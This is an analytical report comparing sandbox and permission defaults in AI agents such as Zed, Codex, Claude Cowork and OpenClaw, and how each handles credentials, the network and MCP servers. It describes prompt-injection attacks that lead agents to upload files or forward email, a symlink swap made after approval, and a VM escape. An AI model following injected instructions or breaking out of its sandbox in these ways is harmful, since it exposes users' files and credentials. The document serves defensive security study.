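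When the agent needs more access, it must specify what it wants and give a reason. The user can grant the request for one action, for the rest of the conversation or always. Git's internal files stay closed to sandboxed commands even if the user approves writes everywhere else, because they can contain hooks, scripts that Git may later run outside the sandbox.

The approval step can be a weak point. Zed describes an attack in which the agent asks for access to a harmless folder, then replaces it with a link to the user's home directory after she approves the request but before the command starts. A sandbox that didn't check for this would give the command access to her home directory. Zed's sandbox detects the swap and blocks the command.

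Zed's sandbox doesn't cover the agent's own editing tool, MCP servers, external agents that users connect to Zed, the ordinary terminal or the language servers that analyze code as the developer types. Someone who uses Zed mainly to run another company's agent gets no protection from the sandbox.

Sandboxing doesn't work for native Windows commands, although the announcement says it is on "for all users". On Windows it requires WSL, where network access is all or nothing, so an agent that needs one package registry has to request access to the whole internet.

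Zed also fails open. On Linux, if bubblewrap is missing or can't create a sandbox, Zed may run the command without one and add a warning to the output. On Windows without WSL, commands run in the normal shell. Failing open is easier to defend in Zed than in Claude Code, because most Zed users never asked for a sandbox. But the warning may come too late to stop the command.

A user can turn off Zed's sandbox by adding "allow_unsandboxed" to her settings. Terminal commands then run with her full rights, and the fetch tool can reach any host. Answering "always" when the agent asks to run a command outside the sandbox may have the same effect, because Zed saves that answer in its permanent sandbox permissions, where the only matching entry is "allow_unsandboxed". If this works as Zed documents it, a developer who is tired of approving one command could turn off the sandbox for all of them.

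### Defaults in six products

The entries for Claude Code, Codex and Zed in the following table come from the companies' documentation, and those for Cursor come from users' reports. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a virtual-machine sandbox for the Mac, also lists Gemini CLI among the tools with their own sandbox. "Not checked" means that the product's behavior was not verified.

| Product and date | Sandbox available on | On by default | Network default | Credential files readable | If the sandbox cannot start |
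|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | macOS, Linux, WSL2 | No | With the sandbox on, new hosts need approval | Yes, unless the user hides them | Commands run without it, unless a setting makes Claude Code exit |
| Codex, May to September 2026 | macOS, Linux, WSL2, native Windows | Yes | Off, with a prompt when a command needs it | Yes, unless a profile hides them | macOS: refuses the command. Linux: warns, further behavior not stated. Windows: weaker sandbox |
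| Zed, July and August 2026 | macOS, Linux, WSL | Yes, from version 1.14 | Off, with a prompt when a command needs it | Yes | Linux: may run the command with a warning. Windows without WSL: normal shell |
| Cursor, October 2025 | macOS, others not checked | Yes, for automatically run commands | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Gemini CLI | Built-in sandbox, platforms not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
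| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Zed's release notes from 16 September to 12 October 2026 list no change to its sandbox, as Zed publishes them weekly.

Claude Code and Codex let users hide credential files from the agent, but the permanent sandbox permissions that Zed documents only widen access, so none of them can stop the agent from reading a file.

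### Why tool makers stop at a process sandbox

A virtual machine could keep credential files from the agent by not sharing the folders that contain them. But a developer's work depends on her own files, programs and services, which are all harder to use from inside a virtual machine.

A virtual machine adds start-up time and memory use because it has to run a second operating system. MicroVMs, which use a stripped-down kernel, reduce this overhead. Prasakis's paper doesn't show how much remains on a laptop, since it gives no start-up or memory figures. In his survey, 4 of 33 current or former sandbox users complained that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine.

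File sharing caused more complaints, with seven of the 33 calling it hard or slow. Prasakis also tested whether a program inside a microVM detects when someone edits a shared file on the Mac, and none of the five products passed. Many developers have tests that rerun whenever they save a file, and those tests could miss the change. OpenAI also tells WSL2 users to keep projects on the Linux side because working across the boundary can be slower and cause permission problems.

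Containers complicate sandboxing because they often have to run inside or next to the sandbox. Docker starts containers through a background service with broad permissions, and a sandboxed command that can send requests to this service may be able to run something outside the sandbox. Zed therefore blocks connections to the service, which also breaks any test that starts its database in Docker.

Codex's own sandbox can also fail inside a container, because the container may block kernel features that the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI recommends relying on the container for isolation and running Codex inside it with full access, but warns that a malicious project can then send out anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

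A standard virtual machine would also have to be available on every system the tool supports. OpenAI couldn't count on one in Windows because the Home editions don't include it. Developers of native Mac applications can't test them in a Linux virtual machine, so they would need an exception.

### A virtual machine for the Mac

SideKernel is Prasakis's attempt to remove these obstacles for users of Claude Code. He built the prototype as a course project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and a session with it works as follows:

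1. The developer types "sidekernel" in her project folder. A program built on Apple's virtualization framework starts a small Linux machine and shares the folder with it in both directions.
2. She runs Claude Code, which comes preinstalled, inside that machine. A proxy on the Mac adds her Claude login to the agent's requests, so the login doesn't have to stay in the virtual machine.
3. If the agent needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, it requests a copy, and she approves or refuses outside the virtual machine.
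4. If the agent starts a web server, SideKernel makes it available on the Mac without further settings.
5. The next session starts a fresh machine. Software she has installed carries over only if she saves it.

Her SSH and cloud keys are safer in SideKernel than under Codex's defaults, because they are outside the shared folder and the agent can't read them without her approval. But SideKernel's network appears to stay open until she turns on a switch that blocks everything except Anthropic's model service. While it is open, a hijacked agent could send the project's .env file anywhere, whereas Codex would first have to ask for network access. Docker's product can allow a single package registry while blocking the rest, but SideKernel can't. SideKernel also shares web servers automatically, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service to the Mac.

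Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tests drawn from the complaints in his survey. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source product, each passed 19. Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each passed 12. Some tests covered convenience, such as pasting an image into a Claude session, and others covered networking or saved software.

Each test records whether a product has a built-in feature, not how secure the product is. All tests count equally, so pasting an image has the same weight as blocking the internet. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel have equal totals, but Docker Sandboxes passed all five networking tests and SideKernel only three. Prasakis designed the tests, did the scoring and built one of the competitors, though he fixed the criteria in advance to limit bias. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security, and he tested it only on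 Macs with M1 and M4 chips.

### Who benefits from a sandbox that is already on

The same survey offers some evidence for turning protection on by default. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Of those who had never used one, 21 had never considered it and 11 knew of no good options (they could choose several answers). The respondents were mostly engineers, and a third worked in security. If so many of them had never considered a sandbox, most ordinary users will probably not turn on an optional one either. But Prasakis recruited respondents through his own network and university, and calls the results anecdotal.

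The survey may also undercount sandbox users. Seven of the 35 respondents who had "never used" a sandbox said that the built-in sandboxing in their coding agent was sufficient. If all seven had it running, the number of current users would rise from 26 to 33, almost half of the sample. But 59 of the 68 respondents used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may have been relying on protection they didn't have.

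The main drawback of default-on protection is that it interrupts work. Wang and colleagues describe closed defaults such as Codex's as safe but obstructive. When Cursor began to run agents' commands in a sandbox in October 2025, a user complained in the forum thread *How do I disable sandbox when agent wants to run commands?* that Cursor should do so only on request. The answer was a setting that restored the old terminal tool. In another thread, *New (?) agent sandbox thing seems pointless*, a user who liked the idea reported that connections to two databases failed every time. Another member explained where to turn the sandbox off.

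Such threads attract people with problems, so they can't show how common the reaction is. OpenAI and Zed don't say in their documentation or announcement posts how many users turn their sandboxes off. The closest figure is from Prasakis's survey, in which 7 of the 33 people who had ever used a sandbox had stopped (21%, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 38%). Six of those seven said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Many of them had probably chosen and set up their sandbox themselves, so people who get one by default might be less patient.

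Leaving the sandbox off can also push people toward unrestricted access. On Windows, Codex users without a sandbox had to choose between constant approvals and full access. Claude Code has an optional sandbox, but many sessions still start with permission checks bypassed, so prompts alone may frustrate users enough to turn the checks off.

In Zed, a user who switches the sandbox off is still covered by separate rules about which tools and commands the agent may use. In Codex, the menu's "Full access" option removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. A developer who chooses it because one database test keeps failing has less protection than a new Claude Code user, who at least has a classifier. Codex's configuration file lets her remove the sandbox and keep the prompts, but she has to know that the settings are separate.

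Users may also trust a sandbox too much when it is on from the first run. OpenAI tells users that they can rely on "enforced limits" as well as on the agent's intentions, and a user who reads this may not expect the agent to have access to her SSH keys. The sandbox also doesn't restrict programs outside it. In July 2026, researchers found that trusted programs outside several agent sandboxes acted on files that agents had written. OpenAI and Zed both warn about this kind of risk in their documentation, but the people a default is meant to help are the least likely to read it.

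Even so, the case for default-on protection is stronger. Someone who never opens the settings gets limits on writes and network access, and someone who turns off only the sandbox is roughly as protected as if it had been opt-in. Too much trust in the sandbox is a real problem, but tool makers can reduce it by hiding common credential files from the start and by stopping to ask when the sandbox can't run. Neither Codex nor Zed hides those files by default. Zed shows the sandbox's current state when the user hovers over a padlock icon, but this helps only users who think to check.

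## Claude Cowork: isolation for users who cannot judge commands

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, such as sorting files and preparing reports or spreadsheets. It grew out of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it first appeared on 12 January 2026 as a preview for Mac users on the Max plan. From the start, it ran in a virtual machine that users did not have to turn on.

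Anthropic chose this design because many office workers can't read a shell command, so they can't judge a permission prompt that shows one. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that finds and deletes every temporary file under a folder. An office manager can't tell from that line whether it will remove clutter or last year's invoices. Anthropic concluded that if approving an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks, the boundary should be absolute, always on and set by an administrator.

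### The first design

Suppose the office manager asks Cowork to turn a folder of receipts into an expense report. In the original version, this happened as follows:

1. She selected the receipts folder, and Cowork started a virtual machine using Apple's own virtualization software. (The Windows version uses Microsoft's.) The machine had its own Linux kernel, file system and list of running programs.
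2. Cowork mounted the receipts folder in the machine, along with a folder named .claude. By Anthropic's account, nothing else on her computer was visible from inside.
3. Her credentials stayed in the computer's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords. The virtual machine received only a token with limited rights for that session.
4. The agent's control loop also ran inside the machine. This is the program that passes the task to the model, receives the actions the model proposes and carries them out.

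The location of the control loop mattered most. Claude Code can let a command run outside its sandbox, but Cowork's first version had no program outside the virtual machine authorized to make such an exception.

The receipts themselves were still at risk because the agent needed access to them. Cowork can reduce that risk by mounting a folder as read-only, or as writable without permission to delete. Administrators can also restrict which folders employees may mount.

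### What moved out of the virtual machine

Anthropic soon moved the control loop from the virtual machine to the user's computer. Before that, any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable, because the agent that might have helped with the problem ran inside that machine.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes the result as of June 2026. Shell commands and any code Claude wrote still ran in the virtual machine, which filtered their network traffic. But the agent now read and wrote files in the connected folders directly on the user's computer, and fetched web pages from there too. A permission system in the application limited these actions.

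Anthropic says the change had minimal security impact. That is fair for code but less convincing for the file tools, because a mistake in the control loop's checks could now expose other files on the computer. In the first design, the same mistake could expose only what the virtual machine contained. Anthropic warns of one possible cause, a link that leads out of a permitted folder, as in the attack Zed describes. It also reports that its own additions failed, while the standard isolation software in its products did not.

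Because of the change, Cowork handles a failed start better than Claude Code or Zed does. If the virtual machine is unavailable, Cowork blocks commands, which are the riskiest actions, and returns the message "workspace unavailable". The file and web tools keep working, so the user isn't locked out of the whole product.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which are add-on programs, out of the virtual machine. It said that they were harder to audit inside, that updates to the virtual machine could break components they relied on, and that some had to communicate with programs on the user's computer, such as a database, which they could not do from inside. Commands and code stayed in the virtual machine, and remote servers, which run on someone else's computer, were unaffected. But local servers lost all isolation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* as of 24 November 2026,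 they run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

### From the desktop to the cloud

The most recent change moved most of Cowork off the user's computer. Anthropic began offering cloud sessions on 7 July 2026, and they were the default by 7 October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The control loop and the agent's code now run on Anthropic's servers, in a sandbox that Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach private network addresses, and all its traffic passes through a proxy that it can't reconfigure.

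Existing desktop installations can still run sessions locally in some cases. But users of the new combined version of chat and Cowork no longer have that option, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* (28 November 2026).

When a cloud session needs a local file, it sends a request through the Claude Desktop app, which checks whether the user has connected the folder. This setup makes the office manager's computer safer from faulty or malicious code, but the receipts Claude opens go to Anthropic's servers for processing. If her employer requires certain documents to stay on its own machines, that is a reason not to connect the folders that contain them.

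| Part of Cowork | First version, January 2026 | Local session, June 2026 | Cloud session, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Virtual machine | User's computer | Anthropic's servers |
| Commands and code | Virtual machine | Virtual machine | Temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Local MCP servers | Virtual machine | User's computer | User's computer, through the desktop app |
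| What limits the agent's file tools | The virtual machine and its mounts | Permission checks in the application | Permission checks in the desktop app |

Two security companies reported in July 2026 that the local virtual machine did not always contain the agent. Researchers at Accomplish AI used a flaw in the machine's Linux kernel to reach files across a Mac, outside the folder they had connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Anthropic closed their report without a direct fix, and that the next version ran in the cloud by default. The version they tested shared the Mac's whole file system with the virtual machine and relied on the guest system to keep the agent away from it, so the kernel flaw exposed far more files than it would have with a narrower share.

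The other report, from Armadin, concerned Windows. Anthropic replied that the attack did not qualify as a vulnerability because the attacker would already have to be running code on the computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). It is reasonable to rank this finding below Accomplish AI's on those grounds, since someone who can already run programs as the user has little need of Cowork to read her files, whereas the Accomplish AI researchers started from an ordinary session and a short message.

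### A permitted address is a permitted set of functions

In the first version, an attacker could steal files without escaping the virtual machine. Cowork's network allowlist included Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. That service also accepts file uploads from anyone with an account. If a document in the connected folder contained a prompt injection, Claude could follow it and upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

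The security firm PromptArmor documented this two days after Cowork's launch. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the underlying problem in Anthropic's chat product and reported it. Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but, according to PromptArmor, had not fixed it. In one of the tests, the manipulation also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, so a better model did not remove the need for a better rule in the proxy.

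Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry grants a capability, because permitting a domain permits every function reachable through it, including those unrelated to the reason for adding it. An administrator who allows a file-sharing site so that Claude can download a template also allows uploads to that site, usually to any customer's account.

The fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that inspects requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those carrying the session's own token. Anthropic's servers could not have done this check because they cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program.

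This solution is hard to apply to other sites. Anthropic runs the service and issues the token, so it knows exactly what a legitimate request looks like. For a file-sharing site, someone would have to write a rule that distinguishes the company's account from a stranger's, and the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic to apply it. An administrator who can't do that has to treat each entry on the list as a possible way out for any data the agent can read. An empty list avoids the problem, and cloud sessions for Enterprise customers start with no network access.

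### What isolation hides from the employer

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It monitors running programs for signs of an attack, such as a word processor reading password files. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine boundary that confined Claude also blocked the EDR, which could detect the virtual machine only as a single process.

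In its 2026 engineering post, Anthropic offered event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, but conceded that this is not the same as live monitoring. In June, Cowork's activity was also missing from Anthropic's audit logs and from its Compliance API, which companies use to collect records of what employees do with Claude. The Compliance API included Cowork by 7 October, and by late November organizations could stream Cowork events to their own monitoring systems. EDR software still can't inspect the virtual machine, and it can't observe cloud sessions because they run on Anthropic's computers.

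Better logs solve only part of this problem. Anthropic points out that when a malicious document gets an agent to send data out, the log shows a successful, properly authorized request. An investigator can tell from the entry which file was sent and when, but not that it was stolen. The tool maker also decides which events to log, whereas EDR gives the employer an independent view.

Moving the control loop and the local MCP servers onto the user's computer probably restored some of that visibility, since they now run as ordinary programs. In local sessions, an employer's security software can therefore watch the least isolated parts of Cowork but not the most isolated one.

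### Who secures a local MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. The maker of a calendar can write one server that offers functions such as "list appointments" to any agent tool that supports the protocol, instead of writing a separate connection for every agent. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic created MCP in late 2024 and gave it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, and that OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it.

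A company can inspect the code of a local server and pin its version so that it won't change without notice, but the server runs with the user's permissions. A remote server has no direct access to the user's computer, but its operator can change its behavior at any time after the user has approved it. Either kind can also pass a prompt injection to the agent in the data it returns, even if the server itself is not malicious.

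In April 2026 the security company OX Security started a public argument over how agent tools launch local MCP servers. A tool launches such a server by running a command, and Anthropic's official software kits for MCP run whatever command the application gives them. If the application lets an outsider influence that command, the outsider can run any program they choose. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a design flaw because every developer who builds on the kits inherits it. OX wanted Anthropic to restrict the kits to an approved list of commands, or to servers declared in advance in a manifest, so that a single change would protect every project that depends on the kits.

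Anthropic declined. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes its reply that this is an explicit part of how local servers work and that the design does "represent a secure default". OX also reports that Anthropic considers the developer responsible for checking the input. The team behind LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, likewise assigned this task to the application's author. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports that OX considers it dangerous to leave this to developers, given their record on security.

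Anthropic's argument has some force. This part of the kit exists to start programs. The application's developer can determine whether a command came from the user's own settings or a stranger's web form, but the kit can't. An approved list would also be less reliable than OX suggests. OX's table includes a vulnerability in a product that had such a list, which the researchers bypassed. Approving a general-purpose launcher permits almost anything it can start, much as allowing a domain permits every function on it.

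But running any command is hard to justify as a secure default. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle, the kit would refuse unknown commands until the developer permitted them. Developers could still run unusual servers, but they would have to consider which commands to allow. OX reports that this default led to more than ten serious vulnerabilities in separate products, which suggests that many developers had not considered it.

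OX's larger numbers need more caution. One project may download a library many times, so 150 million downloads do not mean as many exposed computers. OX found about 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and its figure of 200,000 vulnerable installations is an upper estimate. OX also sells software that detects the problem, and it announced the new detection feature in the same post. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* (Smimite), a developer of an MCP server calls the report worth reading but finds the technical result narrower than the headline.

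A large revision on 28 July 2026 changed the protocol in other respects. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that it moves security enforcement further away from the protocol and onto companies' own systems and developers. Kale, who builds agent systems for businesses, is giving a practitioner's opinion, but his advice that those who deploy MCP should not expect the protocol to provide the protection fits Anthropic's answer to OX.

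### Administrators and users

The OX dispute covers only part of the problem for Cowork. Even if the kits accepted only approved commands, an approved server that was malicious or badly written would still have all the user's rights. OX advises running MCP services in a sandbox, but Anthropic moved Cowork's local servers out of a sandbox.

Anthropic treats local MCP servers like any other software a person might install, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can disable local servers and desktop extensions on the computers they manage. In a related version of Claude Desktop for companies that use third-party platforms, administrators can also install approved servers that users can't remove, and set individual tools to allow, ask or block.

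This works for a company with an IT department that knows about the settings. The office manager with a personal subscription has no administrator, so she has to decide herself. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) noted soon after the launch that Anthropic had placed much of the responsibility for safe use on users. In November, Anthropic's safety guidance still told them they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. It advises them to choose verified extensions and check the permissions each one requests.

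Someone who can't judge a one-line command is unlikely to be better at judging a whole program. Anthropic could argue that users make this choice rarely, have time to think, and can rely on a directory of connectors that Anthropic continues to review. Making this choice occasionally is easier than answering dozens of prompts a day. But OX reports that 9 of 11 MCP registries accepted a malicious test server, although this result may not apply to Anthropic's directory.

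The reasons for moving the servers also don't apply equally to all of them. A server that connects to a database on the same computer may need to run there, but one that only converts documents could run inside a virtual machine with access to a single folder. Anthropic could isolate servers by default and let an administrator exempt those that can't run in isolation. Because Cowork's design assumes that its users lack technical judgment, the tool maker has the strongest duty to limit what a mistaken installation can do.

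### The boundary once connectors are in use

Connectors, Anthropic's name for links to services such as email or a document store, give the agent another way to send data out. Suppose the office manager connects her email so that Cowork can collect receipts from her inbox. One message contains a prompt injection with instructions to forward her bank statements to an outside address. Claude can read the message and send the statements through the same connector. No command has to leave the sandbox, and the network allowlist doesn't block the email because Cowork's network rules don't apply to MCP connections, web search or the agent's use of the Chrome browser.

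If the isolation holds, code that Claude writes or downloads can't search the rest of her computer, and in a cloud session it can't reach the company's internal network. Connector credentials also stay outside the cloud sandbox, so malicious code there can't copy them and use them later. But Anthropic acknowledges in its guidance that isolation doesn't limit what Claude "reads or does" with the access a user has granted.

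Computer use, which Anthropic introduced as a preview in March 2026, removes even more of the protection. It lets Claude click and type in the user's own applications, with no sandbox and no restriction to the connected folders. Claude asks before it uses each application, but the usual prompt before permanently deleting a file doesn't apply.

Once the user adds connectors, safety again depends partly on approvals, which the original design was meant to avoid. These approvals can be easier to understand, though. An office manager who may not recognize a dangerous shell command can probably see that her bank statements shouldn't go to a stranger, if the prompt shows her the attachment and the recipient. In automatic mode, Claude reviews such actions for her. But if she has set the email connector to "Always allow", that review happens only when the connector marks the action as destructive,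 which it may not do for sending an email. On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can turn off permanent approvals for cloud sessions, so that each email needs a new decision.

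## OpenClaw: defaults in a self-hosted open-source assistant

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI assistant that people install on their own computers and control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Its central program, the gateway, receives a message, passes it to an AI model and carries out the actions the model proposes. The owner can text "find the March invoice and send it to my accountant" from a train, and the assistant does the work on her computer at home.

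The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project named Clawdbot. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw two days later. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that the project had no steering committee or security response team in its first months. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and the project then announced that a foundation would take over, a transition Li and colleagues describe as still under way. By late April more than 1,800 people had contributed code.

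The companies behind Claude Code, Codex and Cowork can change a default for all their customers and see how many people turn it off. OpenClaw's users install and configure it themselves, and many leave it running day and night. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the files on a Mac Mini for the tests in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. An agent set up this way reads messages from strangers and can act on them while its owner is asleep.

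### The defaults in OpenClaw's documentation

OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default, according to its documentation of 9 July 2026 and its *Configuration* reference of 8 September, so commands run directly on the owner's computer. They also run without approval prompts, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* of 8 September describes as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". A new OpenClaw user therefore has neither the classifier that Claude Code now starts with nor the sandbox that Codex starts with.

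OpenClaw puts more emphasis on controlling who can give the agent orders. The gateway can require a token, a password, a paired device or a login through a trusted proxy, though the trust-model page doesn't specify which of these a new installation uses. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agent systems, also describes an allowlist for direct messages, with a pairing step for approving new senders.

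Checking the sender doesn't protect against prompt injection. Suppose a user runs OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with her email connected. She asks for a summary of her inbox, and one message contains an instruction to upload her SSH keys. The request came from her, so it passes every sender check. If the model follows the instruction in the email, the command runs with her full permissions and without an approval prompt.

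She could turn on the sandbox for "all" sessions or only for "non-main" ones. "Non-main" leaves out the agent's main session, normally the owner's own chat, so it wouldn't help with the inbox summary. With "all", either of two defaults would stop the upload: sandboxed commands run in a Docker container with no network access, and the container has its own workspace instead of her files. OpenClaw also blocks sharing common credential folders with the container, including those for SSH and Amazon's cloud, unless someone overrides the block. The injected message could still lead the sandboxed agent to misuse her email account if she has given it a way to send mail.

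In theory, this opt-in sandbox is stricter than the default ones in Codex and Zed, which leave credential files readable. Unlike Claude Code's and Zed's, it also fails closed. If the standard container image is missing, sandboxed tasks stop with instructions for building it. But users who install OpenClaw from the npm package registry have to install Docker and build the image themselves. They can also let some tools run outside the sandbox by marking them as "elevated".

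The sandbox has had flaws of its own. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 security advisories that researchers filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 39 concerned the container boundary. The paper found that OpenClaw did not enforce isolation itself, so the strength of the isolation depended on how the container software was configured.

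### Was the default ever tiered?

The April 2026 survey by Wang, Li and Tian classed OpenClaw's defaults as tiered, with looser rules inside the sandbox than outside it. *ClawsBench*, a test of office agents from the same month, also describes tiered defaults but almost reverses the tiers. It reports that OpenClaw denies commands in the sandbox and permits a short allowlist on the host. A study of version 2026.3.12 instead reports that OpenClaw carried out whatever action the model generated, with no second check.

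These accounts can't all describe the same default. OpenClaw may have changed its command rules during the spring, or the researchers may have looked at different parts of the code. The documentation from July and September is clearer and doesn't support the tiered reading. The sandbox is off by default and host commands run without an approval prompt, so OpenClaw is open in the survey's terms, at least for its owner. The documentation's short example of enabling the sandbox uses "non-main", which may have led some readers to think that OpenClaw treats sessions differently by default.

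Even security specialists can get these settings wrong. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's tools as running in hardened Docker sandboxes, but they do so only if someone turns the sandbox on. It also warns that the allowlists apply at several levels (global, agent, session and tool), with complex rules for which level takes precedence. An owner can therefore write a valid rule that doesn't do what she meant, and an automated audit won't detect the mistake.

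### The April 2026 survey of configuration files

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which settings owners choose by collecting every OpenClaw configuration file that GitHub's public search returned on 27 April 2026. The 104 files came from 88 repositories: 49 were templates, 36 were backups of configurations that someone had used, 14 were active deployments and 5 were in the wrong format. Removing duplicates and unreadable files left 82.

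| Files | Sandbox on | Limits on commands | Gateway login set |
|---|---|---|---|
| User backups (36) | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments (14) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All valid files (82) | 0 | 3 | 51 |

None of the 36 backups had a sandbox turned on, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 9.7% for the true rate. If a share p of owners had it on, the chance of finding none in 36 randomly chosen files would be (1 − p)^36. That chance is about 16% when p is 5%. It falls to 2.5%, the error a standard 95% interval allows on each side, when p is 1 − 0.025^(1/36), or 9.7%. For the 14 active deployments, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 23%.

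Zhang and colleagues estimate that more than 40,000 installations are active. If the backups were a random sample of these, almost 3,900 owners could have the sandbox on, and the survey's results would still be plausible.

The effective sample may also be smaller than 36. Cleaning reduced the total from 104 files to 82, but the paper's table still lists 36 backups and 14 deployments. Either all 22 discarded files were templates or in the wrong format, or these two groups still contain duplicates.

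A more serious problem is that the researchers may have searched for the wrong setting, which they name as "tools.sandbox". According to OpenClaw's documentation, "agents.defaults.sandbox.mode" or a similar entry for a single agent turns the sandbox on, and the main switch already had that name in January 2026. The settings under "tools.sandbox" only determine which tools a sandboxed session may use. If the researchers searched for that exact name, they would have counted a file with the sandbox fully on as having no sandbox, and the zero would be an artefact of the search.

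The paper may be using an imprecise name for the right setting, since Zhang and colleagues got the sandbox running for their own experiments, where it stopped the attack they were testing. Searching the same 82 files for the documented switch would settle the question.

The figure for command limits has a different weakness, which is that the survey counts only what each file sets explicitly. An installation uses the default for anything the file leaves out. This doesn't affect the sandbox figure, because the sandbox is off by default. But if *ClawsBench* is right about the April default, many of the 79 files without command limits belonged to installations that had an allowlist anyway. Similarly, only 51 files set a gateway login, but more gateways may have been protected by default.

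Public files are also not a random sample of installations. Careful owners have good reason to keep their configuration private, so the survey probably underrepresents them. It also misses people who isolate OpenClaw in other ways, such as with a separate computer or a virtual machine, because these need no entry in the file. There is a bias in the other direction too, since people who never change the settings have nothing to publish, and their sandbox is off. It is unclear which bias is larger.

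The backups are still informative, since 29 of 36 set a login and none set a limit on commands. Zhang and colleagues conclude that owners think about security but protect the wrong boundary. However, a setup program could have written the login entry, so the difference may reflect what the software fills in more than what owners consider.

### Copied templates and packaged versions

Many owners base their configuration on an existing template. Zhang and colleagues also examined 393 templates from two large community collections. Each is a text file named SOUL.md that describes the agent's personality and rules in ordinary language. Of these, 216 (55%) contain no security instructions, while the other 177 contain rules such as never recording API keys.

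The collections contain no configuration files, so someone who copies a template changes her agent's personality but keeps OpenClaw's default permissions. Like Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, SOUL.md works only if the model follows it, but an owner who reads "never run commands from untrusted content" in her template might believe that she has restricted the agent. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how many people use the templates.

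Some users don't install OpenClaw themselves. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes versions from several Chinese companies. Zhipu's AutoClaw is a desktop app that installs with one click, Tencent's QClaw lets people control a computer through WeChat, and Moonshot's KimiClaw can run in the cloud. In these products, the company makes many of the choices that an owner would otherwise make.

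Those choices can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. With Kimi K2.5 as the model in both, attempts to move from one computer to others on the network succeeded 8.33% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67% on KimiClaw. These percentages are consistent with 1 and 8 successes in 12 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large even for such a small test. Wang, Gao and their co-authors attribute it to KimiClaw's more permissive handling of tools and of long chains of actions.

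### Exposed and exploitable installations

Published counts of OpenClaw installations range from hundreds to more than 220,000, largely because they measure different things.

- Hundreds: In March 2026 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported on administrative interfaces that were open to the internet and leaked complete configuration files, including API keys. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, cite his investigation. This is a count of installations that were actually giving away secrets.
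- More than 40,000: Zhang and colleagues take this number of active installations from the project's telemetry in April 2026. It includes computers that no outsider can reach.
- More than 220,000: *Your Agent, Their Asset* gives this as the number of "deployed instances" and credits the news site HackMag, whose item was about installations exposed to the internet.

The two larger figures conflict, because there can't be more exposed installations than total installations. The telemetry may cover only some owners. An internet scan may also count one computer several times as its address changes, or keep counting installations that have since shut down. None of these papers includes its own scan, and *Your Agent, Their Asset* repeats the 220,000 figure without giving a scanning method. That figure is therefore unsuitable as an estimate of how many people use OpenClaw or how many are at risk.

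An installation is exposed if a stranger can reach its gateway over the internet. The stranger can exploit it only if the gateway has no login, they have a stolen password, or the software has a flaw. Such flaws were common in early 2026. The gateway accounted for 121 of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed, more than any other part, and 54 of those 121 were rated high or critical. But an advisory usually applies to particular versions, so an exposed gateway with a login and current software may be safe from all of these flaws.

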